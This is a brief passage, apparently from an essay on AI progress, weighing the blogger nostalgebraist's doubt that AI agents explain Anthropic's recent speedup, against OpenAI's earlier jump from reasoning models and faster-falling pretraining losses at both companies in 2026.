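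The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), doubts this. OpenAI's progress also became about twice as fast, but that happened in 2024, when its first reasoning models arrived and AI agents were not yet good enough to help much. Each company has sped up only once. Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI and so received the same benefit later.

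This plausibly explains the scores, but it can't explain the losses. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on models before any reinforcement learning, and at both companies it has been falling faster in 2026. Something else must have improved pretraining too, whether or not AI contributed.
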